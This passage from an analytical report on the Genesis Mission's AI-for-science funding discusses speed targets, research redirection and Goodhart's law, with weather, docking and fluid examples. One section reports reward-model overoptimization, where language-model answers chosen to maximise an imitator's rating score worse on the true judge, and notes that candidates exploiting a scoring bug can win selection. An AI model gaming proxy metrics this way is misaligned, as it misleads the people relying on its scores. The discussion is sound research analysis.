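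| Underground energy | University of California Irvine | Map and manage geothermal reservoirs accurately |

At least half of these projects have speed in their title or official description. The underground energy project is the clearest exception, because its stated aim includes accurate mapping.

The money is concentrated in a small share of the projects. The nuclear award is worth $60 million over three years, four times the top of the expected range. It and the 12 October awards total $219 million, if Congress funds the later years. The other 284 projects would share at most $213 million if they are all in Phase I.

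The October winners had not gone through Phase I, which had begun less than three months earlier. Gil said that these teams "have already demonstrated what is possible" when scientists combine AI with their own expertise, data and computing. So far, then, the largest sums have gone to groups that could show results early.

### What the funded models learn to do

The announcements describe what projects are for but seldom how engineers will train or score the models, so identifying the likely training objective takes some inference from the stated aim.

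The nuclear project, Prometheus, is the best example of a target that barely changed between the challenge list and the project. The call repeated the February list's targets for schedules and operating costs, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* describes nearly the same aim for Prometheus, to cut development times and operating costs in half. But engineers can't train a model directly on the cost of finished reactors, because there are too few and each takes years to build. They will need proxies, such as how closely a fast model matches a slow physics simulation, or how many hours an engineer spends correcting a draft license application.

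The RNA project in San Diego has a more concrete first step: making the database of known RNA structures five times larger, so that models can learn from it and researchers can eventually engineer hardier crops and microbes. Developers usually score a structure model on how closely its predictions match known structures, and that score could improve a great deal before anyone grows a better crop. Both the size of the database and the model's error are easy to report within a year. The project's full title includes the phrase "Secure AI Advantage", which echoes the wording of the call.

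A single topic, such as scientific software, can support quite different objectives. Brookhaven Lab's list of Phase I projects includes OPTIX, a Texas State University model for "performance-aware" supercomputer code. Its title closely matches a focus area on training models with code and records of how well it runs, so a likely test is whether the model can predict or improve a program's running time. The same list includes a Johns Hopkins University project to generate verified physics code, where a fast program that gives wrong answers would be a failure. The call supports both projects, so it doesn't force every team to optimize for speed.

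The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* describes a similar mix of aims. The laboratory's director, Jud Virden, expects more efficient automated experiments, cheaper simulations for designing durable structures, and better predictions of water resources. The first two aims mainly concern the cost of research, while the water forecasts will be useful only if they are accurate.

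### Choosing between two grid tools

A hypothetical example from the grid topic shows how a speed target could select the wrong system. Grid operators simulate what would happen if a power line or generator failed. Some failures would cause a violation, meaning that another line would carry too much current or a voltage would leave its safe range. Operators want to know about these cases in advance so they can prevent the violations.

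Suppose two teams build AI tools to replace a slow simulation. Tool A is 50 times faster than the simulation but misses 3% of violations. Tool B is 20 times faster and misses 0.1%.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed | 50 times | 20 times |
| Time for a job that used to take 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of violations missed | 3% | 0.1% |
| Misses among 10,000 violations | 300 | 10 |

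Both tools meet the department's target of decisions 20 to 100 times faster, and ranking them by speed puts tool A first. The same thing can happen within a team that uses speed as its decision gate metric. If it trains several models and keeps the fastest, it will keep the one that resembles tool A, even if nobody writes "ignore violations" into the code.

Operators would probably disagree with that ranking. If the 100-minute job includes all 10,000 violations, tool A saves three more minutes than tool B but misses 290 more violations. Choosing tool A would make sense only if missing a violation did less harm than a delay of about 0.6 seconds.

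A limit on missed violations reverses the ranking. If the department accepted only tools that find at least 99.5% of violations, and then ranked those by speed, tool B would win because tool A would not qualify. Engineers could build the same priority into training by making the penalty for a missed violation much larger than the reward for saving time.

Some accuracy rules would not work, such as one requiring 99% overall accuracy. Suppose the 10,000 violations are spread among a million simulated cases, and neither tool raises false alarms. Tool A is then right in 99.97% of cases and tool B in 99.999%. Both tools would pass, and tool A would still win on speed. The department's target of at least 10% better reliability wouldn't help at the six-month review either, because real outages are too rare and have too many other causes.

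The department could add a suitable limit without changing the challenge, and its reviewers could already ask for one. The department wants projects in one grid focus area to include a rigorous statistical account of uncertainty, and in another it wants operators to be able to check a tool's recommendations. The cybersecurity topic goes further by requiring some applicants to use benchmarks to show how much accuracy they give up for better resistance to attack.

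Such a limit could also change what tool A's developers build. They might program the tool to send the 2% of cases where its predictions are least certain back to the old simulation. That would lengthen the job from two minutes to four, making the tool 25 times faster than the simulation instead of 50. If those cases included 295 of the 300 violations it used to miss, the tool would miss only five and would beat tool B on both speed and safety. With only a speed target, the developers would have no reason to make the change, because it would cut their score in half.

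## How far researchers change direction when governments name the problems

A funding call can change what an AI system optimizes only if researchers respond to it. They might drop their current work to take up the listed problem, or they might continue that work and describe it in the call's terms. Economists have tried to determine which happens by studying records of health grants, military contracts, wartime laboratories and the space program.

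It is hard to measure how far researchers change direction when governments name the problems, because those who win a grant on a topic were usually working near it already. Comparing their papers before and after the grant would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the grant. The better studies therefore use a feature of the funding process, such as a budget limit or a cutoff score, that had little to do with the researchers' own plans.

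### The price of a change of topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on individual scientists, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. But the NIH also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. Myers examined which of the roughly 140,000 scientists who could have applied to these calls did so. The chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was about one in 1,800.

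Myers estimated how far each scientist would have to change direction by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. Two documents count as similar if they share many terms, and rare terms get more weight than common ones.

An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, such as how much less fuel people buy when the price rises. Here it measures how far scientists will move from their earlier work in return for more money. Myers inferred this from scientists' choices among funding calls, because he could not offer the same scientist different sums. The calls differed in how much money they offered and in how close they were to each scientist's work. If scientists regularly pass up a large sum for work on a distant topic, they must be reluctant to move that far.

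Let *V* be the value to a scientist of entering a competition, *p* the money on offer and *s* the similarity between the topic and the scientist's past work. The elasticity is (∂*V*/∂*p*) ÷ (∂*V*/∂*s*), the amount of similarity a scientist would give up for a little more money without feeling worse off. The appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* reports estimates from one version of the model that allows for the number of rivals a scientist would expect. Adding one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity typically varies) to the money on offer raises the chance of applying by 0.041 percentage points, while adding one to similarity raises it by 0.175 points. The elasticity is 0.041 ÷ 0.175, or about 0.23, so it takes more than four standard deviations of extra money to make up for one of lost similarity.

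Myers illustrates the distances with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project of average distance, about one standard deviation further away, would test a DNA vaccine for an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the virologist would be indifferent between the two only if the second came with four times as much money, even though most outsiders would call them the same line of work.

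Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that quotes an earlier draft of the paper, puts the extra cost at $1 million a year. If quadrupling the money adds $1 million, the closer project must offer about $333,000 a year and the more distant one about $1.33 million. These are expected amounts, or the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. With a 50% chance of winning, the awards themselves would have to be about $670,000 and $2.7 million a year.

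Scientists need more money to move further from their current work. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in subject, while NIH awards in his data averaged about $1.9 million over their full term. Targeted calls do attract applicants, but according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, scientists were much more responsive to calls closely aligned with what they were already doing.

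Myers also tested whether the winners changed their research. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, so the money redirected some work. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they tended to attract more productive scientists. His figures could also be too high for some other programs. NIH staff told him that they write targeted calls partly to fill gaps in subjects that scientists had tended to avoid. A more popular subject might need a smaller incentive. Equipment also matters, since a single piece for a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. A chemist who works mainly with simulations could probably change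 direction for less money.

Unlike calls that fill research gaps, many of the Genesis challenges came from work already under way at the national laboratories. By Myers's logic, that makes them cheap to staff, but it also means that much of the money will pay for research close to what the same people would have done without the list.

The size and length of a grant seem to matter less than its topic. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) describes a survey that offered a nationally representative sample of academic researchers a hypothetical grant, varied its terms at random, and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. Most of the effects were small, and researchers may behave differently when the money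 is real. The results still give some reason to think that nine-month awards push teams toward quick, safe work, but they are also a further reason not to attribute too much to the length of the awards.

### Tightly specified calls and open ones

A government that has chosen a field must still decide how precisely to describe what it wants. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the US Air Force tried two approaches at once.

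The Air Force gives research awards to small companies under a federal program called Small Business Innovation Research. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asks for something very specific, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The two kinds ran at the same time, with the same review process and criteria.

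In both, three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force ranked the proposals by total score and funded as many as the budget allowed. If there was money for ten awards, the companies ranked tenth and eleventh were probably about equally promising, but only the tenth got an award, so a later difference between them is likely to be due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if evaluators could adjust their scores to get a favorite funded, but this would have been difficult. For 81% of applicants, at least one of the component scores conflicted with the final decision, as when a winner had a weaker team score than one of the losers.

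The main sample is 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. The table gives the effect of winning compared with narrowly losing.

| Later outcome | Winning an open award | Winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect (estimate of −8.6 points) |
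| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain, and possibly a fall |
| At least one highly original patent | Up 7 points | No effect |
| More awards from the same program | No effect | Up, though the estimate is imprecise |

The researchers measure military adoption by the contracts in the first row, because the armed forces can use a technology from the program only by signing a separate contract for it. Patents count as original if they cite earlier patents from a wide range of fields. The last row covers what policymakers call lock-in, when a company lives off small research awards without ever selling a product. The open awards did better on every measure, even though they were worth about $50,000 each, compared with $150,000 for the conventional ones.

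Companies that applied to open competitions were more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley and to have raised venture capital already, so their better results may partly reflect who applied. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one. Among these, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and the chance of a highly original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear once they controlled for the companies' age, size and technology.

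They also compared the conventional topics with one another. Some topics drew similar proposals, while others drew more varied ones, which suggests that their wording was looser. Winning an award on a looser topic led to more and better patents than winning on a tighter one. This is the study's most useful result for a government writing a challenge list, because it suggests that an agency can gain by loosening its topics without abandoning them.

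The estimate for military contracts has a wide margin of error. The researchers could match contracts to companies but not to particular technologies, so a company might have won its later contract for something unrelated to the award. Under their most pessimistic assumptions about hidden differences between applicants, the advantage of open awards in contracts and venture capital would shrink by about half. Awards on highly specific topics might also take longer to produce benefits, although the researchers found no benefit from conventional awards between 2003 and 2016 either.

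In the open competitions, the Air Force mostly encouraged companies to adapt something they were already developing for private customers, rather than persuading them to change direction. It also learned of uses it had not thought of. This fits with Myers's findings. If changing direction is expensive, a buyer who doesn't insist on it should get more for the same money. But an agency could not rely on this method for a problem that nobody was already working on.

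The Department of Energy's small business awards are a closer comparison for the Genesis Mission. Their topics are broader than the Air Force's conventional ones, often covering a whole part of the energy industry, such as solar hardware and software. In earlier work, Howell found that these awards had strong positive effects, mainly because of companies new to the program. Breadth and openness to newcomers may both have helped. The Genesis call has some of that breadth, but its largest awards have gone to groups that already had results.

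Most of the call's 99 focus areas are less specific than a request for a new aircraft coating, because the applicant can choose the material, the model and often the exact problem. But the applicant has to use AI. The Air Force experiment did not test that combination, which could encourage new ideas or discourage them. A team with a good AI method might find a use the department had not considered, while a team whose best idea doesn't involve AI will either not apply or add AI to its proposal.

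### When a mission moves a whole field

The evidence so far covers fairly small awards over a few years. Much larger programs have changed what a whole country invents. The best-documented example is American research during the Second World War.

The US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to build technology for World War II. Between 1940 and 1945, OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collected the contracts and the resulting patents from archives. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

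Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each of which is one technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s that came from the OSRD. Before the war, patenting had grown at the same rate in clusters that later received heavy OSRD funding as in those that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none. The direction of research also changed. Radar had made up 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940 but 6.6% of the OSRD's. After the war, American invention as a whole shifted toward electronics and communications.

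American researchers appear to have changed direction during World War II. The United States had few people with direct experience of many wartime problems, and academic physicists led most of the major programs. The MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, drew researchers from across the country, and some of them stayed in the area afterward.

The main worry about the estimate is that the OSRD may have picked technologies that were about to grow rapidly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that officials chose projects for their short-run military value and gave little thought to civilian demand after the war. They also found that, in the most heavily funded technologies, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France. The comparison adjusts for each country's patenting in other technologies, so general war damage in Europe would not be enough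 to explain the gap. Some of the growth in the favored clusters may still have come from inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the country.

The wartime effect lasted for decades, whereas Myers saw the effect of an NIH grant disappear within about five years. The two results can both be right, partly because Myers followed individual scientists, while Gross and Sampat followed places and technologies. A field can keep growing after its first recruits leave if new companies and younger researchers replace them. Gross and Sampat found roughly this pattern, with the later growth coming from a broader mix of inventors, including companies that moved in, rather than from the wartime contractors.

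Evaluating a mission early can also miss growth that comes later. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory was based, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to their earlier level. By 1965 the county was producing more than ten times as many of these patents as before the war, but an evaluator in 1949 could reasonably have concluded that the effect had worn off.

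The space race is a less encouraging precedent. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) examines its effects on American manufacturing. Comparing places that won NASA contracts with places that did not could be misleading, because NASA may have favored places that were already strong. According to the American Economic Association, Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties had specialized in space technology before the race began. They could then examine what happened in those places when spending surged. Florida State University (2026) explains that this method separates growth the program caused from capacity that already existed, because it relies on assessments of Soviet capabilities rather than on NASA's own choices.

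Research by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related industries but did not bring long-term gains in productivity. Kantor and Whalley describe the overall economic effects as "only modest", whereas the 2023 draft of *Moonshot*, two years earlier, called them "meaningful". The other findings in the two summaries are nearly identical, so a reader who knows only the draft could have a more favorable view of moonshots than the researchers now hold.

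The contrast with wartime research arises partly because the two pairs of researchers measured different things, and patents in a technology can rise a great deal without much effect on factory productivity. Gross and Sampat do report that in 1980, counties with OSRD patents in electrical and electronic technologies had about 90% more jobs in the matching industries than counties without them. But they had no figures for those jobs before the war, and they could not tell new jobs from jobs that had moved. The huge range of civilian uses for radar and electronics may also help explain the contrast. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a large mission can redirect effort, but much weaker evidence that the country becomes more productive as a result. The Genesis Mission depends on the second claim, since its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering.

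Shifts in medical research funding are less dramatic but easier to compare. Pierre Azoulay and co-authors used a quirk of NIH rules to study how public funding affects patents by private companies. According to Myers, committees organized by type of science review the proposals, but the proposals compete for money from institutes organized by disease. If a committee on bacteria rates two projects equally highly, one can therefore be funded and the other rejected because one institute has more money left. This is a good test of whether extra money for a disease leads to patents. It is a less direct test of whether researchers change direction, because a grant might produce patents by letting scientists do more of what they were already doing.

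Research is often useful outside the subject that justified it. *Scientific Grant Funding*, by Azoulay and Li, gives the example of a National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity", awarded to Ronald Rivest, then a young MIT professor. Although nobody had asked for an encryption method, Rivest and two colleagues used the grant to develop RSA, which became a foundation of secure commerce on the internet. One success can't show how often general grants turn out this well, but it does show that counting only papers on the named topic can understate what a program achieved. This is also true of a program with a narrow topic if its researchers happen to find something useful elsewhere.

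### Telling relabeling from redirection

Relabeling existing work to suit a funder, as in the mission-washing the OECD warns about, can be honest. A chemist who has spent ten years on battery materials can truthfully say the work addresses a new national battery challenge. But if the chemist would have run the same experiments anyway, the challenge has changed only how the work is described.

Relabeling is a particular risk in AI funding, because almost any laboratory can add a machine learning model to a proposal. Many simple evaluations could not detect it. For example, a government that counted papers mentioning AI would see a rise whether its researchers had changed their methods or only their abstracts. Similarity scores based on wording, like the one Myers used, share some of this weakness, because an author can raise the score by borrowing words from the call.

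A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly lost, and would check whether their research changed as well as what they wrote. Suppose that before a call on AI for materials, 20% of each group's papers mentioned AI. Two years later, readers would separate the new papers in which a model affected which experiments the team ran from those that only mentioned AI.

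| Share of papers two years later | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI | 60% | 50% |
| Mention AI only as decoration | 15% | 5% |
| Use AI to choose experiments | 45% | 45% |

The agency could announce that its grantees had tripled their use of AI, from 20% to 60%. But rejected applicants went from 20% to 50%, so most of that increase would have happened without the grant. The remaining ten points are relabeling, since the last row shows that the two groups use AI to choose experiments equally often.

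To check whether a team has changed direction, evaluators would need methods sections, purchase records, computing logs and staff lists as well as abstracts and titles. It would also help to know what each team stopped doing, because a laboratory that took up a new problem with the same number of people must have dropped something. If the same projects are still running under different names, the laboratory has only relabelled its work.

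Comparing winners with losers can't detect a change of direction that both groups share. Everyone who applies has to think about the listed problem, find partners and write a plan, and some losers will go ahead without the money. If they do, the list has redirected both groups, and the gap between them will understate its effect. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare listed topics with similar topics that the government left out, before and after the list appeared. Kantor and Whalley use a version of this method, because they start from what each place could already do.

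### What carries over to AI for science

No one seems to have estimated the causal effect of AI funding on what scientists work on yet. The first Genesis projects are months old, so no one will know for years whether changes of direction last after the grants end.

The department has the records such a study would need, since it received thousands of applications and its reviewers assessed them against set criteria. The cutoff would be less sharp than the Air Force's, because the official who makes the final choice may also consider program priorities and the supply of computing time. Budget limits might provide a better comparison. In April, the department dropped a materials focus area because the office behind it had no money in the call. Researchers in that area could be compared with those in similar areas that stayed in the call, although one focus area is a very small sample.

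Some of the earlier findings probably apply to AI with little change. Researchers who build AI systems have skills, reputations and data they would rather not abandon, so calls will mostly attract people who are already close to the topic. Tightly worded calls will still prevent applicants from proposing ideas the agency hadn't thought of.

AI could make it noticeably easier for researchers to change topic. Part of the difficulty is learning a new field well enough to do useful work in it, and a general model that can search the literature, write code and explain unfamiliar methods should help with that. Software can also move between problems more easily than a laboratory can. The Beijing team's system, for example, handled both solid electrolytes and low-melting alloys.

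But general software will not by itself make equipment, samples and measurements cheaper. Suppose a team would need an extra $1 million a year to take up a listed problem, with $400,000 for equipment and experiments and $600,000 for the time spent learning the field. An AI model that halved the learning time would reduce the extra cost to $700,000, and one that removed the need for learning would still leave $400,000. The saving could be much larger for a purely computational problem, so a list that offers every team the same amount of money will tend to draw more new people to computational problems. A system that is easy to apply to a new problem can also perform badly on it, as the Beijing team's alloy model did with five-element alloys.

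If switching direction were easier, relabeling would also be harder to spot. For example, the URSA agents from Los Alamos are listed under three challenges. They may be doing new work on all three, or the department may be counting one piece of existing software three times. Telling which is true requires looking at what each team has done with the agents.

Easy switching also may not make a mission's effects last. A team that can take up a listed problem in a month can drop it as quickly when the money stops, and Myers found that scientists tended to drift back even when switching was expensive. The wartime program left behind laboratories, trained people and clusters of companies that were hard to move. The closest equivalents for the Genesis Mission would be automated laboratories, shared datasets and researchers who know both AI and a particular science, which take longer to build than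 a model and are harder to show at a six-month review.

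## What happens when an AI system is built to a metric

A team that takes up a listed problem needs a score for its AI system to improve. The score is nearly always a proxy, and a system that gets very good at raising a proxy can make it less informative. This is Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces to the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

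A measure can still be worth using after it becomes a target, so the familiar version of Goodhart's law, which says that such a measure stops being a good one, is a little too strong. How much of its value the measure loses depends on how large its errors are and how they are distributed.

### The simplest form of Goodhart's law

Suppose a team uses a computer to score 1,000 candidate battery materials and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a true value *V* and a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is an error independent of *V*. Both *V* and *E* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

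The highest of 1,000 draws from this bell curve averages about 3.2, which is the true value of the best material in the pool. Scores vary more than true values because they also include errors. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, so the highest score averages about 4.6. Since *V* and *E* have the same distribution, each contributes half of a high score on average. The chosen material therefore has a true value of about 2.3, which is much better than a typical candidate's but only half its score.

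| Candidates scored | Highest score | True value of the chosen candidate | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching more candidate materials widens the gap between the top candidate's score and its actual value, because a larger pool contains larger scoring errors as well as better materials, and picking the top score selects for both.

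Gao and colleagues give the formula for when true values and errors have unequal spreads. If both have a mean of zero, a candidate with score *s* has an expected true value of *s* × Var(*V*) ÷ (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)), where Var(*V*) and Var(*E*) are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the true values and the errors. If the team halved the standard deviation of its errors, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates would have an expected true value of about 2.9. The team would have to search nearly 30 times as many candidates to do as well with the old score.

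In this model, searching more candidates always improves the real value of the one selected, though by less than it improves the score. But a larger search can do harm if a few errors are enormous. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that gives it a score of 20 regardless of its real value, the top scorer among 100 candidates has an average real value of about 1.6. That average falls to about 0.8 with 1,000 candidates and about zero with 10,000, because a pool that large almost certainly contains a candidate that exploits the bug.

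*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same contrast more generally. Normally distributed errors weaken a measure only slowly, whereas power-law errors, which are huge much more often, can leave it negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and find the same kind of effect when extreme values of both are very rare.

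Gao and colleagues observed a rise and fall of this kind in language models. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and kept the one that a small model rated highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's rating of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The rating followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the usual answers of the model that generated them, so it peaked at *d* = α ÷ 2β. Larger imitators had a smaller β, which means that searching too hard did less harm when the imitator was better. The researchers think the fall came mainly from answers unlike any that the imitators had trained on. For example, an imitator might learn that longer answers are better and keep favoring them after extra length has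 stopped helping.

### Why weather models learned to blur

Weather forecasting is the best scientific case to study because forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened, and because developers have changed the metrics. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the next few hours, then use those predictions to forecast further ahead. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, released in 2023, to minimize mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome at each place.

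Scoring forecasts by squared error favors cautious ones. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one town is perfect half the time. When it is wrong, it is off by 10 in both towns, for a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, so its expected error is 100. Meteorologists call counting the error in both towns the double penalty, because the forecast is penalized for missing the storm in one town and again for predicting it in the other. A forecast of strength 5 in both towns is always off by 5 in each, for a total squared error of 5² + 5² = 50. It scores better, although it describes weather that cannot happen and might not persuade either town to prepare.

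Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated how much a model can reduce its squared error by blurring its forecasts. If the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is lowest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 0.8. Shrinking its variation to 60% of the natural amount lowers the error by a fifth, to 0.64, without adding any information about the weather.

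Small features are usually the hardest to predict, so they lose the most detail. GraphCast's grid points are about 28 km apart at the equator, but its five-day forecasts had already lost a quarter of the natural energy in patterns 1,250 km across.

Subich and colleagues, who work for the Canadian government, fixed this by changing the loss. They split the squared error into two parts, one for the wrong amount of variation at each scale and one for variation in the wrong place, and adjusted the second so that a model could no longer reduce it by blurring. Retraining GraphCast took about 26 days on one graphics chip, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. Its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a review of AI weather models, calls this the largest improvement in the literature from changing the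 loss alone.

The eightfold figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the two distances are defined differently. The original model's 1,250 km is the scale at which it lost too much detail, while the new model's 160 km is the scale at which it starts to add more detail than the real weather has. The results for tropical cyclones are easier to interpret. Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian of 2022 within about 125 km of its true position, but the original predicted an unrealistically weak storm. Across that summer's cyclones, the new model corrected most of this weakness and predicted positions equally well, so a comparison based only on position would have shown no improvement.

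### Scoring many forecasts at once

Another remedy is to produce many forecasts, called an ensemble, and score them together. The usual metric is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each place, it is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If half the forecasts put the storm in each town, the score in each town is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If every forecast predicts strength 5 in both towns, the score is 5 − 0 = 5, so blurring no longer improves the score.

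In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) used CRPS to train FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, the company's previous leading model, on 99.9% of the quantities compared, by 6.5% on average. It predicted tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead, although part of that gain came from shorter time steps, which made the storms easier to follow.

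CRPS has its own weakness, because it scores each place separately. Suppose a quarter of the forecasts put a storm in both towns, a quarter put one in neither, and the rest put one in only one town. Each town still has a storm in half the forecasts, so the score is still 2.5, even though half the forecasts are impossible. FGN mostly avoids this problem, probably because all the randomness in each forecast step comes from 32 numbers that affect the whole globe at once. Some of its humidity maps still contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the model's internal mesh, though. The team also had to discard and retrain one of the system's component models because it sometimes produced unstable forecasts. They found the fault by looking at how much variation the forecasts had at each scale.

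The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has gone further in changing the metric. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared 12 training losses for the center's AI model, AIFS. Models trained on plain CRPS had unrealistic small-scale variation, while losses that also accounted for scale produced more realistic weather. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the type of loss, and a few versions overcorrected slightly. The models were small and trained only briefly, so the choice of loss may matter less in larger ones. But *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports the same excess fine detail in models trained on CRPS alone, and its climate model also needed an extra term in the loss.

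ECMWF now uses a loss of this kind for its daily ensemble forecasts. It also runs AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time and, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), was trained to minimize mean squared error. The second version's forecasts are less smooth in some respects and represent the large-scale tropical circulation more realistically. But Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that these improvements "did not translate directly into better verification scores". A team judged only by those scores would have had little reason to make these improvements.

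A good score can also depend on conditions that later change. According to slides from ECMWF (2026), AIFS Single performed very well at first but later began predicting blobs of rain far from any real weather system. The model had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rainfall, and the errors became visible once ECMWF changed the soil moisture data the model started from. ECMWF released a corrected version in August 2025.

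Metrics are also central to a dispute about extreme weather forecasts. Several studies found that physics-based models still predicted record-breaking events better than AI. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that those studies mostly compared unlike things, because an AI model trained on squared error predicts an average of possible outcomes, while a single physics simulation predicts one of them. They instead compared ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2.

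A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to 9% to 16%, so on this measure the AI model was no better than the corrected ensemble. WeatherNext 2 was still better at estimating the probability of a record. Three days ahead, it scored 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 14% for the corrected one. The study covers one year and one kind of extreme, so it doesn't settle the question for wind, but it is strong evidence that the earlier comparisons were unfair.

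### Impossible molecules, slow rivals and stolen answers

Molecular docking predicts how a drug molecule fits into a protein. Developers usually count a prediction as correct if its atoms are, on average, within about 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their true positions. This test doesn't measure whether the predicted molecule could exist. In *PoseBusters* (2024), Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane added checks for faults such as stretched bonds, bent rings and atoms that overlap with the protein. DiffDock, a prominent AI method, passed the distance test on 72% of a well-known set of 85 cases, but passed both the distance test and the added checks on only 47%. On a set of newer cases, the figures were 38% and 12%. Two conventional docking programs each passed both on more than half of the newer cases.

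Many developers now report the PoseBusters checks alongside distance, and AI methods have improved. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 passed the distance test on about 76% of the newer cases in 2024, though 4.4% of its predictions had part of the molecule in mirror image, an error that can matter a great deal in a drug. A later benchmark, *Runs N' Poses* (Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025), sorts cases by how closely they resemble the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar cases, so a high average can partly reflect memorization.

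In research on fluids, machine learning is often compared with weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers reporting that machine learning had beaten a standard numerical method at solving fluid equations, and found that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. They recommend comparing machine learning with an efficient conventional method at equal accuracy or equal running time.

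Comparing an AI model with a more accurate simulation exaggerates the AI's speedup. In a typical two-dimensional simulation, halving the grid spacing requires four times as many points and twice as many time steps, so the program takes about eight times as long. If an AI model is only as accurate as a simulation on a grid four times coarser, comparing it with the fine simulation gives it a speedup of about 64 times, which the coarser simulation would achieve without AI. A Genesis grid team could meet its speed target this way, since "AI advantage" has no common baseline. AI models now beat strong conventional systems at weather forecasting, which is a fluid problem, so the review doesn't show that AI is useless for fluids.

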